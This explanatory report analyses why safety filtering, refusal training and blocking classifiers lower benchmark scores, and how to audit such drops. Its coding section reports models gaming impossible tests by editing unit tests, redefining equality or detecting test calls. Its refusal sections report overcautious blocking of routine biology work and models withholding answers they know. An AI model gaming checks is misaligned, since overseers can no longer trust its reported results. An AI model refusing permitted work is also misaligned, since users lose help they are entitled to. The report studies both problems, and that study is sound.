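A flag also doesn't show that the offensive text is in the ending marked correct. If it is in a wrong ending, a filtered model may find that ending less likely and gain a point. Chizhov and colleagues did not test any filtered models, and no other published work seems to compare flagged and unflagged HellaSwag questions before and after filtering. The idea that filtering lowers HellaSwag scores because the test rewards offensive text is therefore plausible but unproven.

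There doesn't seem to be a similar audit of the novels behind LAMBADA. But one team tested whether LAMBADA passages with offensive words explain the drop after filtering, and found that they don't.

### Passages with and without offensive words

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Cohere, reports that filtered models did worse on LAMBADA and on lm1b, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts separate sentences. The researchers then searched lm1b for the words on their blocklist and found at least one in 2.3% of the examples. Some of these examples were hateful, but others were harmless, such as a news item about a pizza driver whose rear-view camera picked up pornography.

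They then trained two models of 128 million parameters, one on all their text and one on text without the documents that contained a blocklisted word. They tested both on the full benchmarks and again without the examples that contained such words:

| Training text | Test examples | LAMBADA accuracy | lm1b perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | 48.97% | 73.12 |
| Filtered | All | 46.15% | 80.44 |
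| Unfiltered | Without blocklisted words | 48.89% | 85.69 |
| Filtered | Without blocklisted words | 46.17% | 94.31 |

If the offensive examples caused the drop, the gap should close when they are gone. On LAMBADA it shrank only from 2.82 points to 2.72. On lm1b, the filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher than the unfiltered model's in both cases. (Leaving out 2.3% of the examples should not raise perplexity from 73 to 86, so something else probably changed between the two versions of the test, but it affected both models equally.)

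Nearly all of the LAMBADA gap comes from passages with no blocklisted words, so Ngo and colleagues' own experiment doesn't support their claim that the offensive examples partly explain the drop. A model that predicts passages without those words less well has lost some useful ability.

Their larger models make even the size of the loss uncertain. At 355 million parameters, the unfiltered model scored 67.99% on LAMBADA and the one trained on blocklist-filtered text scored 62.19%. But five models trained on text that had passed through the same blocklist and then a second filter scored between 67.10% and 69.13%. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the second filter improved the data. Removing a little more text seems unlikely to reverse almost all of the loss from the blocklist, so the 62.19% may be the result of an unlucky training run.

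### When harmless text resembles the removed text

A passage can resemble the removed text without containing any offensive words. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the effect at DeepMind. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above three different thresholds. They then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on the least and most toxic web pages:

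| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| No filter, smaller model (417 million parameters) | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The mildest filter raised the loss on the most toxic text by 0.54 and on the least toxic text by only 0.03. A benchmark made of toxic text would therefore show a large drop even though the model stayed almost as good at predicting clean text. Some test suites include such text. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, checks its toxicity filters with one that measures how well a model predicts text from 4chan, the social network Gab and the "manosphere", as well as Wikipedia and scientific papers. It plots each source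 separately. An average over all of them would have counted worse prediction of 4chan posts as a loss of quality.

LAMBADA accuracy fell much more than the loss on the least toxic web text would suggest. With the threshold at 0.1, the loss on that text hardly changed, but LAMBADA accuracy dropped by 6.2 points. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted the least toxic text better than the smaller unfiltered model did, but scored 7 points lower on LAMBADA, so general weakness can't explain its lower score. The filters probably removed a lot of text that reads like fiction, including dialogue, quarrels and violence. Welbl and colleagues trained each model once and did not compare it with a model trained on a random selection of the same size, so it is uncertain how much the filter's choice of documents matters.

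Resemblance also depends on what the classifier labels toxic. Perspective scored 27.9% of sampled tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in the English typical of white Americans. After filtering, the models' loss rose more on the tweets in African-American English. It also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well.

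Standard tests may not show these losses. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, studied the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and found only one that reported steps to represent social groups fairly. They also found widespread imbalances by gender, religion and location in the data of 20 benchmarks. If a test rarely asks about women, a model can get worse at answering those questions without losing many points.

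### How a change of vocabulary moves the score

A filter also changes how often ordinary words appear in the training text. Kim and colleagues' cross-entropy measure lets us estimate the effect on a score. If a filter halves a word's share of the training text, −log₂ P(w) rises by one bit, and the cross-entropy rises by Q(w), the word's share of the benchmark. Halving the frequency of words that make up 5% of a benchmark therefore adds about 0.05 bits.

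The rate was about 14 points per bit with text from DCLM and about 8 with text from FineWeb-Edu. At those rates, a difference of 0.05 bits would lower the score by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is as large as some of the gaps developers worry about. Slurs hardly affect this calculation because few test questions contain them, while common words that appear often in the removed documents affect it much more.

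To find the documents that best match a benchmark, Kim and colleagues' filter calculates, for each document in the corpus,

ΔH = H(Q, P without the document) − H(Q, P),

where H is the cross-entropy. A negative value means that the remaining text would match the benchmark better without the document. The filter discards the documents with the lowest values.

They compared the best-matching fifth of each corpus with a random fifth. For 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filter raised the average score on the seven target tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on four other tests rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs.

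Any method that selects text similar to the tests might raise the scores, so a random control doesn't show that vocabulary caused the gain. Kim and colleagues therefore also tried DSIR, an older method that selects documents by short sequences of words. DSIR improved the vocabulary match less, and the target average rose only to 60.2%.

A developer could test a safety filter in a similar way, by training a control model without a set of harmless documents whose removal shifts the data's vocabulary as much as the filter does. If the control model lost as many points as the filtered model, the drop probably didn't come from removing the harmful content itself. The lost points could still reflect lost ability, since text that shares vocabulary with a chemistry exam also tends to teach chemistry.

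The rates per bit are only a rough guide here, because they come from selecting text to match a test, and nobody has shown that they hold for safety filters. The measure also failed to predict which corpus would do best on tests of grammar and arithmetic.

### Leaked answers

Kim and colleagues also checked whether leaked test items could explain their results. They searched up to a million documents from each corpus for any run of 13 words that also appears in a test item. In DCLM, they found matches for 0.64% of MMLU questions, 0.11% of HellaSwag questions and no LAMBADA passages. FineWeb-Edu had matches for 1.39% of MMLU questions and 4.91% of the questions in SciQ, a science exam.

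If a safety filter removed every DCLM page that matched an MMLU question, and accuracy on the matched questions fell from 100% to 45%, the total score would drop by 0.35 points. The true drop could be larger, because the search covered only a sample of each corpus and can't find reworded questions.

To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues removed the matching documents from DCLM, ran their filter again and retrained the model. The filter's gain over random selection fell from 4.13 points to 3.40. Leaked text therefore accounted for at most 0.73 points, or 18%, of the gain.

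It probably accounted for less. When they kept the original models and left the matching questions out of the tests, the gain changed by no more than 0.05 points. If the models had memorised those answers, leaving out the questions should have lowered the gain about as much as retraining did. Scores for the same set-up also varied between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so part of the 0.73 may be due to chance.

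To check a safety filter without retraining a model, the developer can search the removed documents for test questions and then see whether the filtered model's drop in score is concentrated on the questions found there.

### Coding tests that pay for cheating

Programming benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the model's code passes automatic checks called unit tests. A model can sometimes pass without solving the task, for example by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises them and returns the expected values.

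In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tests. They took problems from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the unit tests to contradict the written task. In one variant, they changed one expected result, so that a test might require a program to report that 7 is not prime. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

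GPT-5, the best at programming of the eight models tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the simpler LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. To pass, it sometimes redefined what "equal" means so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often a test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

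On an ordinary benchmark, such passes look the same as real solutions. If a model honestly solves a share h of the tasks and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest, its score is

h + (1 − h)c.

With h = 70% and c = 50%, the model scores 85%. If safety training stopped it from cheating and changed nothing else, it would score 70%, a drop of 15 points with no loss of programming skill.

The inflation in published scores is probably smaller than in this invented example, because SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the model. Zhong and colleagues let the models read and edit them. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on the original, solvable tasks dropped too. Part of that drop may have come from cheating that no longer worked. But tests also show what the code should do, and when models could read the tests without changing them, scores on the solvable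 tasks recovered. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated mainly by editing the tests, so its drop is more likely due to lost information.

Discouraging cheating doesn't have to lower scores much. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from more than 85% to 1% and didn't significantly change its score on the original problems. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and scores on the original tasks dropped only a little. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

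These experiments changed the instructions rather than the training, so they can't show what a model would lose if it were trained not to cheat. A developer could find out by testing the model before and after such training on impossible tasks, on ordinary tasks with visible tests, and on ordinary tasks with hidden tests. If cheating falls and the ordinary score drops only when the tests are visible, the model has probably lost points it used to get by cheating. If the score also drops with hidden tests, the training has probably made the model a worse programmer or too quick to give up.

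## Refusals, abstentions and lost skill after safety training

A pretraining filter removes text before the model can learn from it. Safety fine-tuning and blocking classifiers are applied later, when the model already has its knowledge. If the score drops after these later steps, the model may have lost an ability, or it may still have the answer and not give it. Most benchmarks award no points in either case. *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and is then "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

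The software marks refusals in its logs, so an evaluator can use them to separate refusals from lost skill. The distinction matters because a developer can reverse a refusal by adjusting a classifier, while restoring lost skill requires more training.

### One exam, two scores

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model as both Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, so they have learned the same things. Fable 5 adds classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Programs that call Fable 5 directly get a refusal instead by default, but their developers can turn on the same fallback.

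The testing company Vals AI had Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. It did so because Fable 5 refused a large share of questions, especially on biology and computer security, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest science questions in GPQA, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when it counted Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

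The two scores show roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked. Suppose that the blocked questions were as easy as the others and that Opus 4.8 was as good at them as Fable 5. Both groups of questions then have an accuracy of 93.18%, and if q is the blocked share,

(1 − q) × 93.18% = 55.56%, so q ≈ 0.40.

The assumption is reasonable because Opus 4.8 scored 92.42% on the same exam by itself, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Even if the assumption is wrong, the estimate can't be far off, because both scores come from the same answers. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a block, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the exam. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so they blocked at most 44.4%.

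None of this drop reflects lost knowledge. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but not these classifiers, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own tests. The 55.56% score would understate even a weak student's knowledge, since random guesses on the blocked questions would have raised it to about 66%.

Vals AI's overall index was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it, a difference of only 0.22 points. The index covers a wide range of professional work, and few of its tasks seem to involve the subjects that the classifiers screen for. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its own index and 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. It also cites Anthropic's statement that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The GPQA figure is more informative than the index for a chemist who relies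 on Fable 5, but not for a lawyer.

### Pure and practical evaluation

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes two ways to test such a model. A "pure" evaluation tries to measure Fable 5's own ability, without help from Opus 4.8. A "practical" evaluation includes the refusals and fallbacks, because customers get them too. Both of Vals AI's scores are practical. On GPQA, the model scores 93% as used by customers who have turned on the fallback and 56% as used by those who haven't.

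Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they could not run a full pure evaluation and could only look at the questions that Fable 5 had answered itself. A practical score, on the other hand, goes out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Anthropic had favoured broad coverage in order to launch sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards.

Anthropic could run both kinds of test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own, so replacing Mythos 5 with it on a random fifth of the attempts should lower the score by only about 1.1 points, but the actual drop was 3.7 points. Fable 5 may have switched on tasks where Opus 4.8 is particularly weak, or taking over in the middle of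 a task may be harder than starting it. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also account for the extra 2.6 points.

A score that includes refusals may also be a poor measure of the model's training, because a separate classifier often does the refusing. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 4% of the routine tasks after reasoning about them, but the provider's filter blocked another 40% before the model could answer or refuse. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs.

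Some refusals also come partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's benchmarks, the September version of Fable usually began an analysis before a safeguard stopped it. Half of these attempts had completed at least four commands. An evaluator who sorts tasks into "answered" and "refused" therefore needs a rule for tasks that were started but not finished.

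### Answers that survive a refusal

With Fable 5, a separate program does the blocking, and Mythos 5 shows how the model performs without it. When the model itself has learned to refuse, researchers can't simply remove the refusals and test again, but they can look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers when it refuses.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, did this with 26 models and 864 survey questions about life and values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They asked each model how people in a given country would answer, or to answer as one of them. Real survey responses supplied the comparison. Models with full assistant training refused 23.9% of the time on 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence, and 12.4% of the time on 47 harmless ones.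 (The paper calls the difference of 11.5 points a "safety tax", although it is a difference between refusal rates and not a loss of accuracy.)

For each refusal, the team took the probabilities of the valid answers on the survey's scale at the first token of the model's reply and rescaled them to add up to one. The average answer under these probabilities, ŷ, is the model's hidden prediction. If y is the average human answer, the score is

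1 − |ŷ − y| / (length of the scale),

so a perfect match scores 1. On the sensitive questions, the hidden predictions scored 0.718 when the models refused, and the open answers scored 0.690 when they didn't. In one illustration, 84% of the people surveyed had said no, and the model put 88% of its probability on no while refusing to answer. The team calls this an "alignment veto": the model has formed a fairly accurate answer, and its safety training keeps it from writing the answer down.

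Comparing 0.718 with 0.690 only weakly supports this, because the two figures cover different questions. If the models refused the questions on which public opinion is easiest to predict, those questions would score higher even without a veto. The difference is also small, and the averages no longer differed in this way when the team used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The team takes this to mean that the effect is limited to the few subjects that safety training targets.

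Two other results are more convincing. In the open model OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% to 35.7% over three successive stages of fine-tuning, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667. If the training had destroyed knowledge, that accuracy should have fallen. The team also found a direction in a model's internal space that controls refusal. They could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by strengthening or weakening this direction. When they removed it, the model wrote the answer its probabilities had favoured.

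Withholding does not explain every bad answer. Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 fitted the pattern of a model holding back a good answer. On another 9, mostly about equality between men and women, the models answered readily but incorrectly.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know, which is called an abstention. Users usually prefer this to a made-up answer, such as an invented dosage, but benchmarks usually treat it as a mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the well-known tests that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

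Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why a model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure, if the test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Training a model to stop guessing when it is unsure will therefore lower its score even if it has forgotten nothing.

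Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The instructions name a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain. A model that is 90% sure should expect to gain 0.6. Setting t to 0.25 on a four-option test makes the penalty a third of a point, at which random guessing earns nothing on average.

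OpenAI gives a real case from SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, the test counts questions that a model does not attempt separately from its mistakes. The first three columns of figures here come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and the last applies a penalty of one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
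|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many mistakes. The newer model scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. It would also have matched o4-mini's accuracy if it had guessed at the questions it skipped and got only 4% of them right, so the accuracy gap is no evidence that it has less knowledge. The penalty column is only a rough guide, because neither model was told about the penalty before answering. If they had been, both might have abstained more. At −4 points per wrong answer, even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

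A penalty doesn't solve the problem of safety refusals. When a classifier blocks a chemistry question that the model would almost certainly get right, the model loses the point at any value of t. Evaluators have to count these refusals separately from mistakes and abstentions.

### Skill that safety training removes

Refusals and abstentions can't plausibly explain some drops. The classic example is InstructGPT, which scored below GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. These tests contain few questions that a cautious assistant would refuse. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the drops to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for producing answers that labellers liked but not for keeping its other skills.

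They paired each update that raised the labellers' predicted approval with one that improved the model's prediction of ordinary pretraining text. This greatly reduced the losses without making labellers like the answers less. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still lower on two reading tests and on translation. They also tried holding the model closer to its starting point, which worked less well. Sun and colleagues point out that mixing in old data takes more computing and requires the developer to find the right proportions.

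Much larger losses appeared when researchers gave safety training to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Alibaba's Qwen. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 harmful questions from a set they call DirectRefusal, where each question comes with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. Another copy trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which contains long reasoning about harmful requests. They then tested all versions on two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, and measured how often each gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions:

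| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure and cut its average accuracy by half. On MATH500, the model solved about 214 fewer of the 500 problems, too many to be due to chance. The loss from SafeChain is less certain. The model got three fewer questions right on AIME24, 14 fewer on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH500, and only the MATH500 drop exceeds two standard errors.

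Huang and colleagues conclude that safety training degrades reasoning, but they don't report how often the models refused the mathematics problems. A model trained on nothing but refusals for five passes over the data might well refuse some of them. It might also have learned to think only briefly, as in its training examples, and so have stopped using a skill it still has. Brief thinking can't explain the whole drop, because the model ended up below the original Qwen, which never had any reasoning training. Searching the model's answers for refusals would show how much of the rest of the drop they caused.

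One published conversation suggests that the model lost skill after SafeChain training, although a single example is weak evidence. A user asks for the "f word" in Spanish. The original model works through several candidates and arrives at the right one. After SafeChain training, the model still tries to answer and offers other vulgar words, but it doesn't find the right one.

The trade-off between safety and skill is also less regular than the name "safety tax" implies. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more reasoning models. After training on SafeChain, a DeepSeek model answered two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, answered 16 fewer correctly and became no safer, with a rate of harmful answers of 29.5% before the training and 30.5% after. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek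 model lost less skill because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and so resembled its own writing.

The length of the training examples may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and skill, but the very short thoughts in DirectRefusal did the most damage.

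### Safety training that steers around other skills

Newer methods try to prevent the loss by restricting how safety training may change the model. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, call theirs NSPO. A language model consists largely of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights, W. The team ran 1,000 ordinary prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, the layer's output on those inputs becomes

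(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK.

If ΔK = 0, the output stays the same. NSPO therefore removes the part of every training step that would change the output on the ordinary prompts. In practice, hardly any direction leaves the output exactly unchanged, so NSPO also keeps directions that change it very little.

These are some of their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. DPO-S is an older method that trains on pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last column gives the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, that succeeded:

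| Model | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (instructions) | LiveCodeBench | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.79% | 75.44% | 96.15% | 13.37% | 7.50% |
| DPO-S | 57.78% | 62.55% | 93.60% | 10.71% | 5.67% |
| NSPO | 63.64% | 76.42% | 93.23% | 13.43% | 0.18% |

Niu and colleagues write that NSPO's losses are mostly within 1% and at worst 2.67%, but their results include a slightly larger loss, Llama's 2.92 points on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval consists of open requests, which a model can refuse, so Llama might be refusing more requests rather than have lost skill. Llama lost at most 0.71 points on any of the other six tests of general ability, and a Qwen model lost at most 0.04 points on any of the seven.

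The older method, DPO-S, lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 12.9 points but Qwen's by only 1.0. A large drop on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the drop on another.

The mathematics prompts in NSPO's 1,000-prompt sample came from GSM8K, so its good results on that benchmark are for the kind of problem the method was protecting. NSPO doesn't guarantee the same protection for skills that are very different from those in the sample. MMLU and LiveCodeBench are better evidence of how well it preserves skills, because the sample included no prompts from them.

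Sun and colleagues' method is similar, but protects the directions in which training would improve the model on a small set of general tasks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply the idea to reasoning models. Let g_s be the direction in which safety training wants to move the weights, and g_r the direction that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, so that their product g_s · g_r is negative, the method uses

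g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

in place of g_s. This subtracts exactly the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. If they don't conflict, the step stays as it is. The paper describes the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The mathematical guarantee is narrower: it holds to first order, meaning for very small steps, and for the reasoning problems in the training data. Training takes many steps of finite size, and small losses can add up, so the developer still has to run the benchmarks.

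### Scoring only the answered questions

The obvious way to separate withholding from loss is to leave out the refused questions and score the rest. If a model refuses a fifth of a test but does as well as ever on the other four fifths, its skill is probably intact. Done properly, this splits the score gap into two parts. Let r be the share of questions that the safety-trained model refuses, and suppose that the baseline model refuses none. Then

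score gap = (1 − r)(b₁ − s₁) + r b₂,

where b₁ and s₁ are the accuracies of the baseline and the safety-trained model on the questions that the safety-trained model answers, and b₂ is the baseline's accuracy on the questions it refuses. The first part is lost skill, and the second is points lost to refusals.

Both models have to face the same questions. It is tempting to compare the safety-trained model's accuracy on the questions it answered with the baseline's published score on the whole test, and that can be badly wrong. Here is an invented test of 1,000 questions on which safety training has cost the model 5 points of skill across the board. It also refuses 200 of the hard questions:

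| Questions | Number | Baseline right | Safety-trained model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 425 |
| Hard, answered | 300 | 150 | 135 |
| Hard, refused | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 560 (56%) |

On the 800 questions it answered, the safety-trained model got 560 right, or 70%. The baseline also scored 70% on the whole test, so comparing these two scores suggests no lost skill. But the baseline got 600 of the same 800 questions right, or 75%. Of the 14-point gap on the whole test, 10 points come from withheld answers and 4 from lost skill. If the model had refused easy questions instead, comparing its score on answered questions with the baseline's whole-test score would have overstated the loss.

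This kind of selection occurs in real results. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the September model needed a fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. It scored 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. It therefore got 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone right (42%), and 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback (16%). The 42% covers only a quarter of the benchmark, and those tasks were apparently not typical of the whole.

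The same figures show that the equal-difficulty assumption can be unreliable. The calculation that gave 40% for GPQA would put the blocked share on SRE Bench at 53%, but the real figure was 74%. It worked for GPQA because nearly every answer was right, which left little room for the groups to differ. On SRE Bench, either the blocked tasks were harder or the fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, were weaker. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If it also did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks, those tasks are harder.

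*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback. On those same tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks Fable 5 completed were about as hard as the full set, at least for that model. Fable 5's 22.8% is therefore probably a fair estimate of its ability on the full benchmark.

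Abstentions distort accuracy on attempted questions even more than classifiers do, because a model that abstains when unsure selects the questions it finds easiest. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted and o4-mini on 24%. Some of that difference must come from skipping hard questions. To work out how much, an evaluator would need more than these totals, namely o4-mini's accuracy on the questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted.

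Even a careful comparison doesn't cover the questions the model refused, and the model may have lost skill on those too. If they are multiple choice, an evaluator can test them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MMLU. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse. Fine-tuning can still shift those probabilities towards one letter, so it is wise to shuffle the options and ask again. If a classifier blocks questions before they reach the model, only the developer can test the model on them, by switching the classifier off and asking again.

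## Auditing a score gap item by item

Separating refused questions from answered ones splits a score gap into two parts. An item audit splits it further by checking what each question asks, what its marked answer gives credit for, and whether that answer is correct. The audit requires both models' answers and people to read the questions, but no new training runs.

### The procedure

1. Run the baseline and the new model on the same items, with the same prompts and scoring, and save each model's answer to every item.
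2. Give the items to labellers who can't see either model's answers. For each item, they record whether it tests target knowledge, whether the marked answer is correct and whether that answer is objectionable.
3. Sort the items into five groups: refused, faulty key, objectionable marked answer, target knowledge and ordinary. If an item fits several groups, put it in the first one on this list.
4. In each group, count the items that only the baseline got right (lost) and those that only the new model got right (gained). The net loss is the difference.
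5. Compare the net loss on ordinary items with its standard error, √(lost + gained), which is the paired formula in terms of items.

The evaluator has to identify refusals from the logs or saved answers, since the questions alone don't show which ones a model refused. A virology question with a wrong answer key is classified as a faulty-key item, because a point on it is poor evidence of what the model knows about viruses.

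Reading every question on a test as long as MMLU is a lot of work, but items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap. So the evaluator can give the labellers only the items whose result changed, in both directions and in random order, and still get the exact net loss for each group. Labelling only these items doesn't show how large the groups are or how well either model does on them.

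### An invented example

Suppose a developer filters a model's training data and also trains it to refuse some requests. On a test of 2,000 items, it scores 66%, compared with 70% for the baseline, a net loss of 80 items. All the figures here are invented:

| Group | Items | Baseline right | New model right | Lost | Gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | 120 | 90 | 48 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
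| Faulty key | 60 | 36 | 28 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Objectionable marked answer | 40 | 30 | 16 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Refused | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 1,768 | 1,234 | 1,228 | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| Whole test | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,320 | 169 | 89 | 80 |

Just over half of the net loss is on knowledge that the developer meant to remove. The ordinary group accounts for only 6 items of the loss, although 150 of its items changed in one direction or the other. The standard error of that group's net change is √150, or about 12 items, so a loss of 6 could easily be due to chance.

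This result also doesn't show that the model kept all its useful ability. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 18 items to a loss of 30, or 1.5 points on the whole test. With a margin of one point, or 20 items, the model would fail an equivalence test because the 90% interval extends to a loss of 26. Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs. Still, even a loss of 30 ordinary items would be well under half of the 80.

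The loss on items with faulty keys is uncertain too. The result changed on twenty of those items, which gives a standard error of about 4.5, so a net loss of 8 is less than two standard errors. For the items with objectionable answers, the developer should check what the new model answered instead. If it replaced one stereotype with another, the lost point does not reflect an improvement.

Losing the 42 items of target knowledge may still hurt legitimate users, such as a doctor treating a rare infection. Labellers could also mark the questions that any student would find in an ordinary textbook. If 30 of the 42 were marked this way, the filter would have removed mostly harmless knowledge, and the developer would have to argue that the protection was worth the loss. Counting items can't settle that argument, because it depends on how much a doctor's lost answer matters compared with an attacker's.

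### Who should label the items

Labellers need to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong answer. The people who built the filter should not label items, because they have an interest in finding that every lost item was target knowledge. At least two people should label each item independently so that their rate of agreement can be measured.

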